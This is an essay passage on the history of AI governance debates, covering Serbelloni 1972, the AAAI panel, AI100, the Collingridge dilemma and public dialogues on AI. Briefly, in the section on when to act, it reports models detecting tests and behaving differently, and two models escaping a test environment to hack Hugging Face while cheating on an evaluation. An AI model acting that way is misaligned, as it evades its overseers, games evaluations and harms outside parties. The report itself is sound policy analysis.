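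McCarthy had a different reason for waiting. In the speech he prepared for the meeting, he predicted that AI would help people understand the consequences of alternative policies much better than they could in 1972. If so, it made sense to wait for that help before deciding how to govern AI. But this was a confident forecast about a technology with few successes, so he could not consistently use it to argue that forecasting was premature.

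The evidence for bad faith is weaker than the word "disingenuous" suggests. Powell takes McCarthy's phrase "too early to speculate" from a 2016 book by the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden. Boden also wrote that McCarthy refused to attend, which Powell shows is wrong. The letters of June 1972 are better evidence of what people thought at the time. In one, Balfour doubted the time was right for such an exercise, and in another the villa's director reported similar doubts in the group.

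Someone could also think it too early to act but not too early to speculate. An engineer can list the ways a bridge might collapse before anyone has designed it, and still see no point in writing safety rules yet. Powell accepts that the group may have believed it was too early to act, and also argues firmly that worry about funding helped to shape its conclusion. Powell is more tentative about individuals, writing that Lighthill's report "might have influenced" Michie's priorities and that further research is needed to show how money and faith in AI combined in each participant's thinking.

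Michie's later actions make a cynical reading even harder to sustain, because he had the most to lose from bad publicity yet kept returning to the subject. He asked for £4,000 for a two-year study, although Balfour had warned him that the others showed little support for one. He tried to hold a second conference at Spetsai in Greece in 1974, 1975 and 1976, and invited the historian Michael Hurst and the Labour politician Shirley Williams, but could not find enough money or participants. He raised the subject again at a workshop in Leningrad in 1977 and proposed an undergraduate course on it at Edinburgh. Most of the others seem to have lost interest.

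A better criticism is that the group gave one answer to very different risks. A machine takeover was remote in 1972, but governments could already use computer files to monitor their citizens without intelligent machines. Other people were acting on that danger. Sweden passed the first national data-protection law in 1973, and the United States passed its Privacy Act in 1974.

### The AAAI panel, 2008–09

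Horvitz, who worked at Microsoft Research, set up the AAAI's Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures in 2008 and chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University. The AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists twenty-five participants, including Boden, Andrew Ng and Sebastian Thrun, who had led the team behind Stanford's self-driving car. After several months of calls and emails, most of them met at Asilomar on 21 and 22 February 2009.

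The panel divided into three subgroups. One considered popular fears about the long term, including the "intelligence explosion", in which computers design more intelligent computers, and those do the same. The statistician Jack Good, a close friend of Michie's from Bletchley Park, had described the idea in a paper that Michie chose as background reading for Serbelloni. The panel doubted that there would be an intelligence explosion or that people would lose control of intelligent systems on a large scale, but its members wanted more research on checking what complex systems might do. Some also wanted a clearer definition of an intelligence explosion so that researchers could judge how likely one was.

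A second subgroup looked at nearer-term problems, such as privacy and the handover of control between people and machines. It also imagined malicious software that would spend a long time learning about its victims before attacking them. Horvitz and Selman knew of no such attack, but reported that the panel wanted work on defences to begin "in advance of evidence". So the panel was willing to prepare for some harms without waiting for proof, perhaps in this case because everyone knows that criminals exist.

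The remaining subgroup, on law and ethics, discussed who should pay when an autonomous system makes a costly mistake, and how people would respond to machines that seem to care about them but feel nothing.

The chairs chose Asilomar partly for its association with the 1975 meeting on recombinant DNA, but they stressed the differences. The biologists had met during a moratorium, when their field was moving very fast. AI had made "relatively graceful, ongoing progress", and its researchers openly expressed some disappointment with the pace.

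The panel therefore advised researchers to share with the public "the rationale for the overall comfort of scientists" and turn attention to practical, shorter-term problems. This advice depended on the rationale being good, but the interim report of August 2009 gave almost no rationale beyond the field's slow progress. In July, six panellists had presented highlights to fellow researchers in a one-hour session at a conference in Pasadena, according to IJCAI's *AAAI Study on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009).

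### The mood changes

About five years later, Selman recalled in *Intelligence Explosion*, a set of slides for a talk, that the panel had seen no great urgency and had found the warnings from outside the field too alarmist. Selman added that a "good fraction" of AI researchers had since changed their minds.

Selman's main explanation was that machine perception had started to work. For fifty years, researchers had built programs for planning and reasoning on the assumption that something else would supply a description of the world. Neural networks, which learn from examples, could now produce that description from images and sound, which made the older techniques much more useful. The core ideas behind neural networks dated from the 1980s but needed far more data and computing power. Researchers had not predicted this success, and many had moved away from neural networks. Selman still listed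 common sense as an unknown. For example, if a large ball crashes through a table "because it was made of Styrofoam", a machine needs common sense to tell that "it" means the table, which today's chatbots do easily.

The change of mood did not produce agreement on what to do. Selman thought researchers might agree to ban lethal autonomous drones, but he preferred to build safeguards into AI systems, such as provable limits on their behaviour or a separate program to monitor them.

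The panel had raised more questions than one panel could settle, so early in 2014 Horvitz proposed a hundred-year programme of study to Stanford University, which accepted it that June. Under the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, or AI100, a standing committee recruits a new panel every five years to assess the field and make recommendations. The committee can also commission special studies between panels.

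Horvitz listed eighteen topics in his outline. One was the loss of control of AI systems, which he wanted to address through "study, dialog, and communication". He thought studies might either calm people by showing that the feared outcomes were impossible or help prevent those outcomes. He expected the harm from slow adoption, including avoidable deaths in hospitals, to keep outweighing the concerns people had voiced about AI. He also asked whether premature anxiety might lead to a "slow down or shutdown" of valuable research.

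The 2015 open letter that Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk signed also asked for research, but on different grounds. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) gave examples of this research. It recommended that researchers learn to prove that a system meets its specification, and to check that the specification is what people want. A robot vacuum cleaner told to collect as much dirt as possible, for example, could keep emptying its container and cleaning up the same dirt. For the longer term, the paper recommended studying how to build systems that do not resist being switched off.

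Earlier advocates of study had relied on the low probability of disaster. Russell and colleagues argued that the probability need not be high to justify a modest research budget, just as people insure their homes although few homes burn down. They also warned against confident dismissals. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford called nuclear energy "moonshine", less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

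The comparison with insurance is a good argument for funding safety research, but unlike insurance, which pays out after a fire, the research is useful only if it succeeds before the harm occurs. If it might not finish in time, someone has to consider slowing the technology down. The letter and the paper proposed neither a pause nor any public process. The paper mentions the public mainly in questions for further research, such as how lawyers, ethicists and policymakers should engage people on the risks that a self-driving car may take. Even this modest programme had led some critics to call its supporters "anti-AI", a label that Russell and colleagues rejected.

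### What AI100 found

AI100 lets later readers check the experts' expectations against events. Four of the seven members of its first standing committee had served on the 2009 AAAI panel, as had five of the seventeen members of its first study panel, including the chair, Peter Stone. Sheila McIlraith, who also served on the AAAI panel, now chairs the standing committee, according to AI100.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (2016), Stone's AI100 panel found no reason to think AI was an imminent threat to humankind. It said superhuman robots were neither on the horizon nor "probably even possible", and predicted that advances would come gradually, which would make it easier to adapt. The panel opposed "more" or "stricter" regulation for its own sake. It wanted governments to hire more technical experts and fund more research on AI's social effects. It warned that fear and suspicion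 could slow AI or drive it underground, which would also impede work on safety. The report covered only life in a typical North American city, so it left out military uses.

By 2021 the tone had changed, and the second report was titled *Gathering Strength, Gathering Storms*. Its panel chair, Michael Littman, saw public conversation moving from excitement to concern about fair and ethical use of AI, according to The Brown Daily Herald's *AI100 report hones in on latest social ethical issues around artificial intelligence* (2021).

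The third report came out on 10 November 2026. Smith (2026), in *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*, lists its main findings: risks once seen as pure science fiction are now emerging, military AI has gone from speculation to active use in war, and even five years ago few people predicted where AI would be today. The panel also found that the public has had little say in how companies and governments develop and use AI. According to Infobae's *Stanford midió cinco años de inteligencia artificial* (2026), the panel wants people to treat the direction of AI as a collective decision instead of as fate.

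### The timing argument, premise by premise

The case for studying now and acting later rests on five premises, some much stronger than others.

One premise of the argument is that the dangerous machines are a long way off. In 1972 this was true of machines with human-level intelligence, since nobody came close to building one for the rest of the century. It was less clearly true in 2009, thirteen years before ChatGPT. Although that is a long time in computing, it is a short time in which to negotiate a treaty. The premise also doesn't apply to harms that need no advanced AI, such as the misuse of databases.

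Experts have a poor record of predicting AI progress, which weakens the argument that it will be gradual enough to give warning. Selman's colleagues did not foresee the success of neural networks, and the 2026 panel found that few people had foreseen the progress of the last five years. Experts have also expected some things too soon. The 2016 panel thought self-driving cars would soon be commonplace, and a decade later most Americans still drive themselves. Such overestimates may make a particular alarm less credible, but they don't make the next surprise more likely to come with a warning.

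The argument that waiting will show people what to do is partly right. The researchers at Serbelloni mostly wrote programs that reasoned with explicit symbols and rules. As Powell points out, the field later largely abandoned that approach for neural networks, and many of the harms on the group's list then came from methods it had not considered. Technical standards written in 1972 would have covered the wrong programs. A law on who may search a police database would have lasted better, because it would apply however the search worked. People also learn little by waiting unless someone studies AI's effects on society, and as late as 2016 Stone's panel thought society was spending too little on that research.

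*Acting early does more harm than it prevents.* Horvitz's point about hospitals is a serious objection to a broad halt, because patients would die because hospitals lacked software that already worked. It is a much weaker objection to modest measures. In November 1972 Michie himself suggested auditing computer programs and teaching people how to use intelligent systems, and neither would have stopped any research.

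The argument depends on the premise that it will still be possible to act later, but this is the premise its supporters have said the least about. Horvitz and Selman did not discuss it in their report on the AAAI panel, and Powell describes no discussion of it at Serbelloni. If people lose the ability to control a technology while they are studying it, they may learn what to do too late.

### The Collingridge dilemma

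David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, wrote *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) about this problem. When a technology is new, people can change it fairly easily but do not know what harm it will do. By the time they know, companies have invested in it and people have arranged their lives around it, so changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples was an early British royal commission on the motor car, which thought the most serious problem was dust from untarred roads. Governments now know far more about the harm cars do, but they have to deal with cities built for driving.

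Some invented numbers show how this affects the timing argument. To control a technology, a government has to choose the right rule and then make it stick. Suppose its chances of doing each change as follows:

| Year | Chance of choosing the right rule | Chance of making it stick | Chance of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 90% | 9% |
| 10 | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| 20 | 90% | 10% | 9% |

In the table, the government does better by waiting for the first ten years. After that, waiting makes things worse, so advice to wait that was right at first is wrong by year 15. Real governments have no such table, and control can fall suddenly, for example when a company releases a product that millions of people start using within weeks.

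Selman said in his slides that a ban on lethal autonomous drones was feasible, but that restricting the underlying technologies would be much harder because face recognition already existed and cars and trading systems needed autonomy. Stone's panel acknowledged that near-term decisions would probably have long-lasting effects. That is a reason to take early regulation more seriously than the panel did.

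The dilemma does not prove that early action is right, since anyone who demands a ban when a technology is new is mostly guessing. Late action can also work. Governments phased out leaded petrol and ozone-depleting chemicals decades after both had come into wide use. It helped that substitutes were available and that the damage was not yet overwhelming.

Collingridge himself advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct, looking for mistakes early, and not depending on a technology so heavily that mistakes become too hard to fix. For AI, that might mean audits, public records of failures, and permits that expire unless renewed. These measures reduce the need to choose between studying and acting, because they restrict the technology a little and produce some of the knowledge that people were waiting for.

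### When "later" arrives

The Serbelloni group did not define "any significant degree" of development, so its members could have signed the same conclusion again ten or twenty years later. Anyone who says it is too early to act should be able to say what evidence would change their mind.

The most obvious evidence that it is time to act is recorded harm. The AI Incident Database, which collects reports of AI systems going wrong, recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026). That is a rise of 55%, but the number would also rise if more people used AI or journalists paid more attention to it. If the number of users doubled over the same period, incidents per user fell. Recorded harm is a good basis for ordinary safety rules, because regulators can see what went wrong and fix it, but a bad basis for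 dealing with a disaster that people could not recover from.

For that kind of risk, a failure to show that something is safe may be enough to justify acting. According to the International AI Safety Report (2026), several companies added stronger safeguards to new models in 2025, without waiting for an attack, because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. But tests can rarely rule anything out completely, so applying this standard strictly would justify stopping almost any work. Tests are also becoming less reliable, because some models can detect when they are being tested and behave differently.

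Near misses are more persuasive than laboratory results because they show what can happen outside the laboratory. In July 2026, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had left an isolated test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to Infobae, nobody had ordered this, and the models were trying to cheat on an evaluation. The circumstances were unusual because OpenAI was testing the models' hacking ability with the normal protections off. The incident also fell far short of the large-scale loss of control that the AAAI panel had doubted. But it showed that an AI system could escape its developers' restrictions and attack an outside company, which makes it hard to justify leaving the whole subject for later.

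A failed forecast can matter even if nobody has been hurt. The AAAI panel was reassured largely by slow progress, and Selman later said that working machine perception was the main reason researchers changed their minds. The panel could have written in 2009 that a breakthrough in perception would be a reason to reconsider. Its members would then have had to reopen the question by about 2014 and make a decision as well as commission a study.

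## Informing the public or listening to it

The AAAI panel wanted researchers to explain to the public why they felt comfortable about AI. Other scientists who have called for "public discussion" or "debate" wanted something quite different, and some have used these terms in more than one sense.

Take a robot that reminds an older person to take medicine and alerts a nurse after a fall. Its developers might talk to the public for any of these reasons:

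- **Correcting misconceptions.** They explain that the robot has no feelings and cannot diagnose an illness. They succeed if people describe the robot more accurately afterwards.
- **Protecting funding and trust.** They want customers to accept the robot and taxpayers to keep paying for the research. They succeed if support holds up, even if nobody understands the robot any better.
- **Learning what people value.** They ask older people how much privacy they would give up for a faster response to a fall, and change the design to suit.
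- **Sharing the decision.** Older people get a say in whether care homes use the robot at all.

Developers can correct misconceptions and protect their funding without any response from the public, but they need one to learn what people value or to share a decision. A useful test of any call for public discussion is therefore whether the public's response could have changed what was built.

### The deficit model

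The deficit model is the view that people worry about science because they know too little about it. If that is right, scientists can reduce the worry by teaching people the facts. The name comes from the model's critics, and few scientists would use it to describe their own views.

British science policy followed something like this model from 1985, when the geneticist Walter Bodmer wrote a report for the Royal Society that made promoting public understanding part of every scientist's job. *See-through Science* (Wilsdon and Willis, 2004), a pamphlet for the think tank Demos, describes the initiatives that followed, including a Committee on the Public Understanding of Science. American surveys had been measuring the supposed deficit for years, with questions such as whether the earth goes round the sun.

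Bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease, badly damaged this approach. For years British ministers told people that beef was safe, but in March 1996 they announced that BSE was the most likely cause of a new and fatal brain disease in humans. The experts had not known whether beef was safe, so people who worried about it were not missing facts that the experts had. The government had sounded much surer than the experts were.

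The dispute over genetically modified (GM) crops also showed that teaching people genetics does not answer all their questions. Researchers at Lancaster University, whose work Wilsdon and Willis cite, compared public attitudes to GM and to information technology. Policymakers tended to ask only what the risks were, while members of the public also asked what surprises might follow, who would be in charge of dealing with them, and whether those people deserved trust.

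In 2000 the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee published *Science and Society*, which called for "a new mood of dialogue". The committee concluded that people who seem hostile to science may really be objecting when experts treat an issue as entirely scientific and so exclude the public's other concerns. According to Hansard (2001), Lord Jenkin of Roding, who chaired the inquiry, later read this paragraph to the House. He said that scientists should listen to the public as well as inform it, and that regulators should work in the open unless they had a reason not to. BSE was prominent in the report's opening paragraph, but the committee also mentioned unease about information technology, according to Down To Earth's *Demystifying science*.

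The government accepted almost all of the committee's 26 recommendations. It refused to create separate funding to reward scientists for communicating, although many had no training in it and some universities apparently discouraged it. In *Twenty years after influential Lords report*, experts told Research Professional News that people were still ignoring the recommendations.

The committee may have exaggerated the "crisis of trust". Soft Machines' *Uncertainties about public engagement*, a blog post about a later Demos report, cites a British poll in which 86% of people thought science made a good contribution to society. Jenkin had himself called the situation a paradox, since the public had an obvious appetite for popular science. The poll is good evidence that the public had not turned against science, but the case for listening did not depend on such hostility, because people can admire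 science and still doubt a minister's assurance that beef is safe.

### Asking earlier, and asking about more than risk

Wilsdon and Willis thought that public dialogue usually came too late. Critics said this of "GM Nation?", a public debate on genetic modification held in Britain in 2003, after companies and research institutions had committed themselves to the technology. Wilsdon and Willis proposed moving engagement "upstream", to when researchers were still choosing what to work on.

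Public dialogue needs more than good timing to influence policy. In 1994 the Science Museum and a research council held a conference in London on plant biotechnology, at which a panel of ordinary citizens questioned experts over three days. It was early by British standards, but one commentator said it took place in "a political cul-de-sac". Nobody had arranged for the panel's conclusions to reach policymakers.

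The sociologist Brian Wynne, who had advised the Lords inquiry, thought that most of the new commitment to engagement was "something of a mirage". Organisers no longer assumed that the public merely lacked facts, but they still assumed that experts knew what worried the public, namely safety, and they built the discussions around it. Wynne argued that people also cared about the purposes behind the research. A session on a product's safety offers little to a participant who wants to ask why anyone needs the product.

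Early engagement runs into the Collingridge dilemma, because nobody yet knows what the technology will do. Wilsdon and Willis's partial answer was to discuss who owns a technology, who benefits and what it is for. A funder can settle who will own the results of a research grant before the work starts, but it is much harder to say then who will benefit from something as general as machine learning.

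The government's ten-year science strategy of 2004 promised upstream debate partly so that public scepticism would not hold back technologies that were ready for use. A minister with that aim may listen carefully, but will probably regard the dialogue as a failure if people reject the technology.

### Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility

While British scientists mostly dealt with a public they thought too worried, a group of American computer scientists thought the public was not worried enough. In October 1981, researchers from Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center and Stanford University formed an electronic discussion group, and in 1982 they turned it into Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR), according to Stanford University Libraries' *Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, Records, 1980-2007*. Their first concern was the use of computers in nuclear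 war.

*From closed world discourse to digital utopianism* (Finn and DuPont, 2020) reconstructs CPSR's first decade from archives and interviews with seven of its leading figures. The founders copied Physicians for Social Responsibility, a group of doctors who used their professional standing to oppose nuclear war. CPSR's early guidelines made education its main work and ruled out lobbying for specific legislation.

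CPSR's published aims included encouraging the public to discuss, and take responsibility for, decisions about computers in systems critical to society. It also aimed to dispel the myth that such systems are infallible. This resembles the deficit model in reverse, since CPSR thought ignorance made people too confident and hoped that facts would make them worry.

CPSR campaigned mainly against the Strategic Defense Initiative, or "Star Wars", which President Reagan announced in March 1983 as a defence against Soviet nuclear missiles. CPSR argued that the software would be too large and complex to trust. Engineers normally find a program's remaining errors by using it, but nobody could test this one realistically without a nuclear war. David Parnas, a computer scientist who resigned from the programme's advisory panel in 1985, reached a similar conclusion, and CPSR circulated his reports. Its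 members also toured the country with a slide show.

Severo Ornstein, Brian Smith and Lucy Suchman, three of CPSR's leaders, applied the argument to AI in 1984. The Pentagon's research agency had begun a programme that included an autonomous vehicle, an assistant for pilots and a system for managing battles at sea. The three leaders wrote that AI, like any computer system, might act inappropriately in situations nobody had anticipated, so people should not use it for decisions that could have devastating consequences.

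Members of Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR) debated whether to say that automated weapons were wrong or only that they would not work. The leadership mostly chose the technical argument, which matched its expertise. That gave CPSR authority, but it left the public with little to discuss except whether the experts were right. An objection based on unreliability also no longer applies if somebody makes the system reliable.

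Public opinion could have changed the Strategic Defense Initiative, because voters elected Congress and Congress controlled the money. CPSR gave people arguments to use rather than collecting their opinions. The programme still cost about $22 billion over eight years, far less than the $400 billion to $800 billion some people had expected. The end of the Cold War explains the difference at least as well as anything CPSR did.

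CPSR had clearer results when it dealt with an organisation directly. In 1988 it reported on the FBI's plans to upgrade its national crime database, and the FBI dropped a proposed feature for tracking people's movements, including those of people who had not been charged with a crime. CPSR's president, Eric Roberts, later wrote that the report had been publicly credited with this. In this case specialists changed the design of the system, and the public's views played little part.

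CPSR also hosted the first US conference on participatory design, a Scandinavian practice in which workers help to design the systems they will use. Participatory design passes the test better than anything else CPSR promoted, because users give their views while the designers are still making choices, although it suits office systems better than missile defence.

John McCarthy took a more optimistic view of the profession's duty. In a 1984 note, SAILDART's *Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility*, he wrote that computer professionals were responsible for recognising opportunities to improve society and helping to realise them. This was a fair point to make to a group that spent much of its time explaining what computers could not do, because people deciding about a technology need to hear about both its possible benefits and its limits.

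### The British documents of 2009 and 2010

*Autonomous Systems*, published by Britain's Royal Academy of Engineering in August 2009, recommended public engagement on driverless vehicles, "smart homes" that monitor their occupants, and artificial companions. It called for the government to consult drivers before investing in automated roads. It also recommended asking older people, rather than assuming, whether monitoring at home would make them feel independent or abandoned, and designers could have used their answers.

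The Academy was less sure what to do with the opinions gathered. It suggested that if a line of research caused concern, people could either scrutinise the research more closely or address the public's attitudes through communication. It gave no rule for choosing between these very different responses. It said that public opinion should not be the only criterion for funding research, which is reasonable, since a majority may see no point in a device that a few disabled people badly need. It also opposed a moratorium on every area of research where there was evidence of concern.

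Its historical examples support this less well than they seem to. The Academy recalled that people once objected to railways and heart transplants, which most people now value. But both technologies succeeded, so they cannot show how often early objectors were right. British surgeons also stopped transplanting hearts for most of the 1970s because the first patients had died so soon, and resumed in 1979. Transplants still became accepted, and patients were probably better off for the halt. Parliament responded to the danger of railways by providing for government inspectors in 1840.

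The report came from a roundtable of fifteen people from universities, industry, defence research and the Highways Agency, none of whom attended as an ordinary member of the public. In the same year, the Academy commissioned a more open exercise, a public dialogue on the engineering of living organisms, published as *Synthetic Biology* (2009). For autonomous systems it only recommended engagement, so the public had no chance to change anything. Years later, in *How safe is safe enough*, a policy centre led by the Academy was still calling for public debate on autonomous transport.

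In September 2010 two British research funders, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC) and the Arts and Humanities Research Council, gathered another group of experts to write rules for robotics. They produced five principles, which in outline are:

1. Nobody should design robots solely or mainly to kill or harm people, except in the interests of national security.
2. Humans, not robots, are responsible agents, and should design and operate robots to comply with the law, including on privacy.
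3. Robots are products, and designers should make them safe and secure.
4. Designers should not use a robot's appearance of feeling to exploit vulnerable users, who should be able to tell that it is a machine.
5. It should be clear who is legally responsible for each robot.

The group added some messages for researchers, one of which committed them to correcting misconceptions by contacting journalists who published mistaken accounts of robots. The principles could also affect what companies build. A manufacturer following the fourth might change a companion robot for people with dementia so that it no longer pretends to miss them. But experts decided on the principles on the public's behalf, including the exception for national security, which is a political judgment the public might well have wanted to discuss.

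Winfield and Jirotka (2018) report in *Ethical governance is essential to building trust in robotics and artificial intelligence* that the British Standards Institution later incorporated the principles into BS 8611, a guide to the ethical design of robots published in April 2016. The guide covers how designers can identify and reduce ethical harms, such as deception and loss of privacy, but companies are not required to follow it.

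### Hauert's budget and Winfield's politics

In May 2015 *Nature* asked four researchers to write about the ethics of AI. Stuart Russell urged colleagues to take a position on autonomous weapons. Sabine Hauert, a roboticist at the University of Bristol, wrote about publicity in "Shape the debate, don't shy from it".

Hauert complained that exaggerated headlines had driven some researchers to stop talking to the media and the public. This left people with a one-sided story about lost jobs and dangerous machines, and misconceptions could then influence policy and funding. Researchers had good reasons for keeping quiet, since they had little time or training and universities rarely rewarded outreach. The Lords committee had heard much the same fifteen years earlier. Hauert wanted funders to count views and shares as well as academic citations, and proposed that AI and robotics organisations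 worldwide pool a small part of their budgets, say 0.1%, for communication.

A laboratory that spends £5 million a year would contribute £5,000, which is too little to hire anyone. Two hundred such laboratories would together raise £1 million a year, enough for a professional team. By comparison, the Royal Society announced after the Lords report that it had received a gift of £1 million over five years for its work on dialogue.

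Hauert's proposal mostly fails the test of whether the public's answers could change what was built. The pooled money would help the field reach more people, but Hauert set none of it aside for finding out what they thought. Counting views also rewards attention more than understanding, and a frightening video can attract many views. Hauert's own practice was more open than the proposal, having included the use of social media to collect designs from the public for swarms of tiny robots to treat cancer. Those contributors could influence how the robots worked, but not whether to make them.

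Alan Winfield, a roboticist at the University of the West of England who helped write the EPSRC principles, wanted the public to consider that second question. *Robotics needs to get political* (2015) reproduces his opening statement from a public debate. It appeared on Robohub, a website Hauert had co-founded to connect roboticists with the public. Winfield had once believed that brilliant inventions would improve society simply by being brilliant, but he had come to fear that robots might mainly enrich the very rich. He said that robotics was too important to leave to free-market capitalism.

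He argued that ethics needed "teeth", so principles had to become standards and then legislation. Society also had to debate and reach an informed consensus about what robots should do and, more importantly, should not do. If Parliament turned such a consensus into law, the public could stop a product altogether, so this proposal comes closer than the others here to sharing the decision with the public.

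Winfield did not explain how millions of people would reach a consensus, or what should happen if they failed to. The closest his statement came to a procedure was the draft of BS 8611, which the standards body had just published for comment. A reader could get a clause changed, but manufacturers would still be free to ignore it.

Three years later Winfield and Jirotka supported a more definite arrangement, a "machine intelligence commission" that would lead public debates and recommend regulation to Parliament. They wanted it partly to build trust, warning that the public might otherwise reject intelligent machines as Europeans had rejected GM food. The two aims are compatible as long as the commission is free to recommend that a product not go ahead.

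Some survey results in their paper bear on the deficit model. In a 2014 European survey, 82% of people who had experience of robots viewed them positively, compared with 60% of those who had none. Familiarity may explain the difference by removing worry, but people who already like robots are also more likely to use them. In the same survey, 64% of respondents had a positive view of robots and 89% thought the technology needed careful management. At least 53% must therefore have held both opinions, so evidently people didn't want control over robots only because they disliked them.

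### In defence of telling people things

People cannot deliberate about something they have never heard of, so public dialogue also requires communication, which critics of the deficit model can make sound like a lesser activity, or even a trick. The Royal Society's *Data governance* (2017), a review of British studies of public attitudes to data, found little awareness of machine learning. Most participants in the Society's own dialogue knew very little about it, though they had already come across programs that used it. Organisers of any dialogue therefore have to begin by informing participants, and somebody has to decide what to tell them.

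New facts do not consistently reassure or alarm people. The review describes one study in which participants were surprised by how much data government departments shared. In another, participants had expected the departments to link more data than they did, and most were reassured to learn of the barriers to linking it. Both groups could then judge how the departments actually handled data.

Communication also reaches far more people than dialogue. A citizens' jury may have twenty members, while a newspaper article or video can reach a hundred thousand people. Those readers and viewers get no formal say, but they can vote, complain, join a union or decline to buy the product. CPSR relied on this when it took its slide show on missile defence around the country.

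This defence works best when the speakers are free to give bad news. Hauert offered researchers help from professional communicators but wanted the researchers to control the final story. That control protects them from being misquoted, but also lets them leave out whatever might embarrass the laboratory. A pooled fund would be more useful to the public if it also paid for independent journalists and critics within the field, though the organisations contributing their 0.1% might then be less keen to join.

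## How public dialogues on AI are run and what they found

A public dialogue on AI takes months to arrange, and the organisers' choices at every stage can change what the participants conclude.

### From the question to the reply

The sponsor usually starts by choosing the question. A sponsor who asks how the police should use face matching, rather than whether they should, assumes that they will. In 2019 two British citizens' juries considered whether AI systems should explain their decisions "even if that results in less accurate decisions". In *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021) acknowledge that a simple program is sometimes as accurate as a complex one, in which case nobody has to choose between accuracy and explanation.

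Organisers then recruit the participants, ideally by writing to people at random, but most people don't reply. For an assembly in French-speaking Switzerland in 2025, the AI centre at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, wrote to 7,000 people. A questionnaire was answered by 734 of them, and 177 offered to attend for four days. According to the EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), 49% of these volunteers had a university-level education and 7% placed themselves well to the political right, compared with 44% and 11% of everyone who answered. The organisers partly corrected for these differences when they drew the final forty by lot, but they couldn't correct for anything they hadn't measured, and they knew little about the 90% who never answered.

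Someone also has to write the briefing materials and decide what to leave out. For the 2019 juries, three outsiders with no stake in the result checked them for bias. The organisers still chose the AI systems' accuracy figures to give jurors a clear choice, and real systems might perform quite differently.

The choice of specialists can matter as much as the written materials. The 2019 jurors heard about medical uses of AI from a patient waiting for a kidney and a support worker from the Stroke Association. They heard about hiring and criminal justice from people who would use the systems, such as recruitment agency staff, rather than from people the systems would be used to assess. The researchers listed this as a limitation of the study.

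Confident speakers may sway everyone else during the discussion. Facilitators try to prevent this by dividing people into small groups, and the 2019 jurors voted anonymously.

Whoever writes the report decides which opinions to emphasise. The Swiss participants watched on a large screen as the organisers edited their proposals, and they approved the final wording. When a research company writes the report, participants may never see how it summarised their views.

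Finally, someone with authority has to reply to the recommendations. A sponsor that promises in advance to answer each one by a set date has to explain any refusal in public. Without that promise, it can adopt the ones it already liked and say nothing about the rest. No authority had made such a promise to the Swiss assembly, whose proposals the organisers called "a working basis" for further thought.

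### The Royal Society study

The Royal Society began a project on machine learning in November 2015 and commissioned the polling company Ipsos MORI to study public opinion for it. Ipsos MORI's *Public views of Machine Learning* (2017) covers a consultation by survey, a dialogue held through a series of group discussions, and an online community.

Between 22 January and 8 February 2016, interviewers questioned 978 people aged 15 and over in their homes across Great Britain. Only 9% had heard the term "machine learning", and 3% thought they knew at least a fair amount about it. But 89% had heard of at least one of eight uses of machine learning, ranging from speech recognition (76%) to computers that invest in the stock market (30%).

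The interviewers then explained the term and asked about the technology's risks and benefits. Of the people asked, 29% thought the benefits were bigger, 29% thought the risks were bigger, 36% thought they were equal and 7% did not know. Ipsos MORI called this an "even split", which is true of the two sides but makes it easy to miss that the largest group chose neither.

Opinions varied much more about particular uses:

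| Use | Benefits bigger | Risks bigger |
|---|---|---|
| Facial recognition to catch criminals | 61% | 15% |
| Computers that recognise speech and answer questions | 54% | 13% |
| Driverless vehicles | 27% | 45% |
| Robots that make their own decisions, for the armed forces | 22% | 48% |

The question's wording probably raised support for facial recognition, because it mentioned catching criminals but not the risk of wrongly identifying innocent people. Such errors were among the problems that later led the ACM committee to call for a suspension.

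The survey also contained a small experiment on human oversight. Respondents imagined giving their retirement savings to a company whose computer chose the investments. For half of them, the computer invested the money by itself, and 44% were "not at all comfortable". For the other half, a human adviser had to approve each choice, and the figure fell to 25%, though 62% were still uncomfortable to some degree.

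On the role of government, 37% wanted private companies to develop machine learning under rules, 34% wanted the government to fund research, and 12% wanted neither funding nor rules. Another 8% wanted the government to act against machine learning, for example by passing laws to discourage research, which was the survey's closest measure of support for a halt. Ipsos MORI combined the first two groups and reported that 71% wanted the government to play some role, a figure that leaves out the 8% who wanted it to act against the technology. Respondents could choose only one answer, so anyone who wanted both funding and rules had to pick one.

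The discussions took place after the survey. In March 2016, 28 people in London and 27 in Birmingham met on a Friday evening and all day Saturday. Two other groups met for one evening each: ten people in Oxford who were comfortable with technology, and eight in Huddersfield who tended to rely heavily on public services. Ipsos MORI recruited them in the street, using quotas to get a mix of ages and backgrounds.

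Participants discussed eight areas, including cancer screening, robots that help older people, crime prediction and machine-written poetry. For the poetry, the organisers showed a video containing one poem by a program and one by Gertrude Stein, without saying which was which. Most people thought a human had written the program's poem. The organisers had picked an unusually abstract poem of Stein's, so the comparison was not very fair, but it led to a good discussion. Some participants cared only about how a poem affected them, while others thought that art had to come from a person's experience.

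When people decided whether they liked a use of machine learning, they tended to ask five questions:

1. Who is behind it, and what are their motives?
2. Who will benefit, and is it only a company?
3. Does the job need a machine, or can people already do it well?
4. Is a machine appropriate here, or would it replace valuable human contact?
5. Will the machine decide by itself, and how serious would a mistake be?

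Only the fifth is mainly about safety, which supports Brian Wynne's complaint that organisers concentrate too much on risk. The participants had little interest in how the algorithms worked, and generally assumed that people would stop using a system that failed. This was probably too optimistic, since an organisation may keep a flawed program because it is cheap or because nobody has noticed the flaw. One Birmingham group did worry that a hidden error could go on unfairly refusing people.

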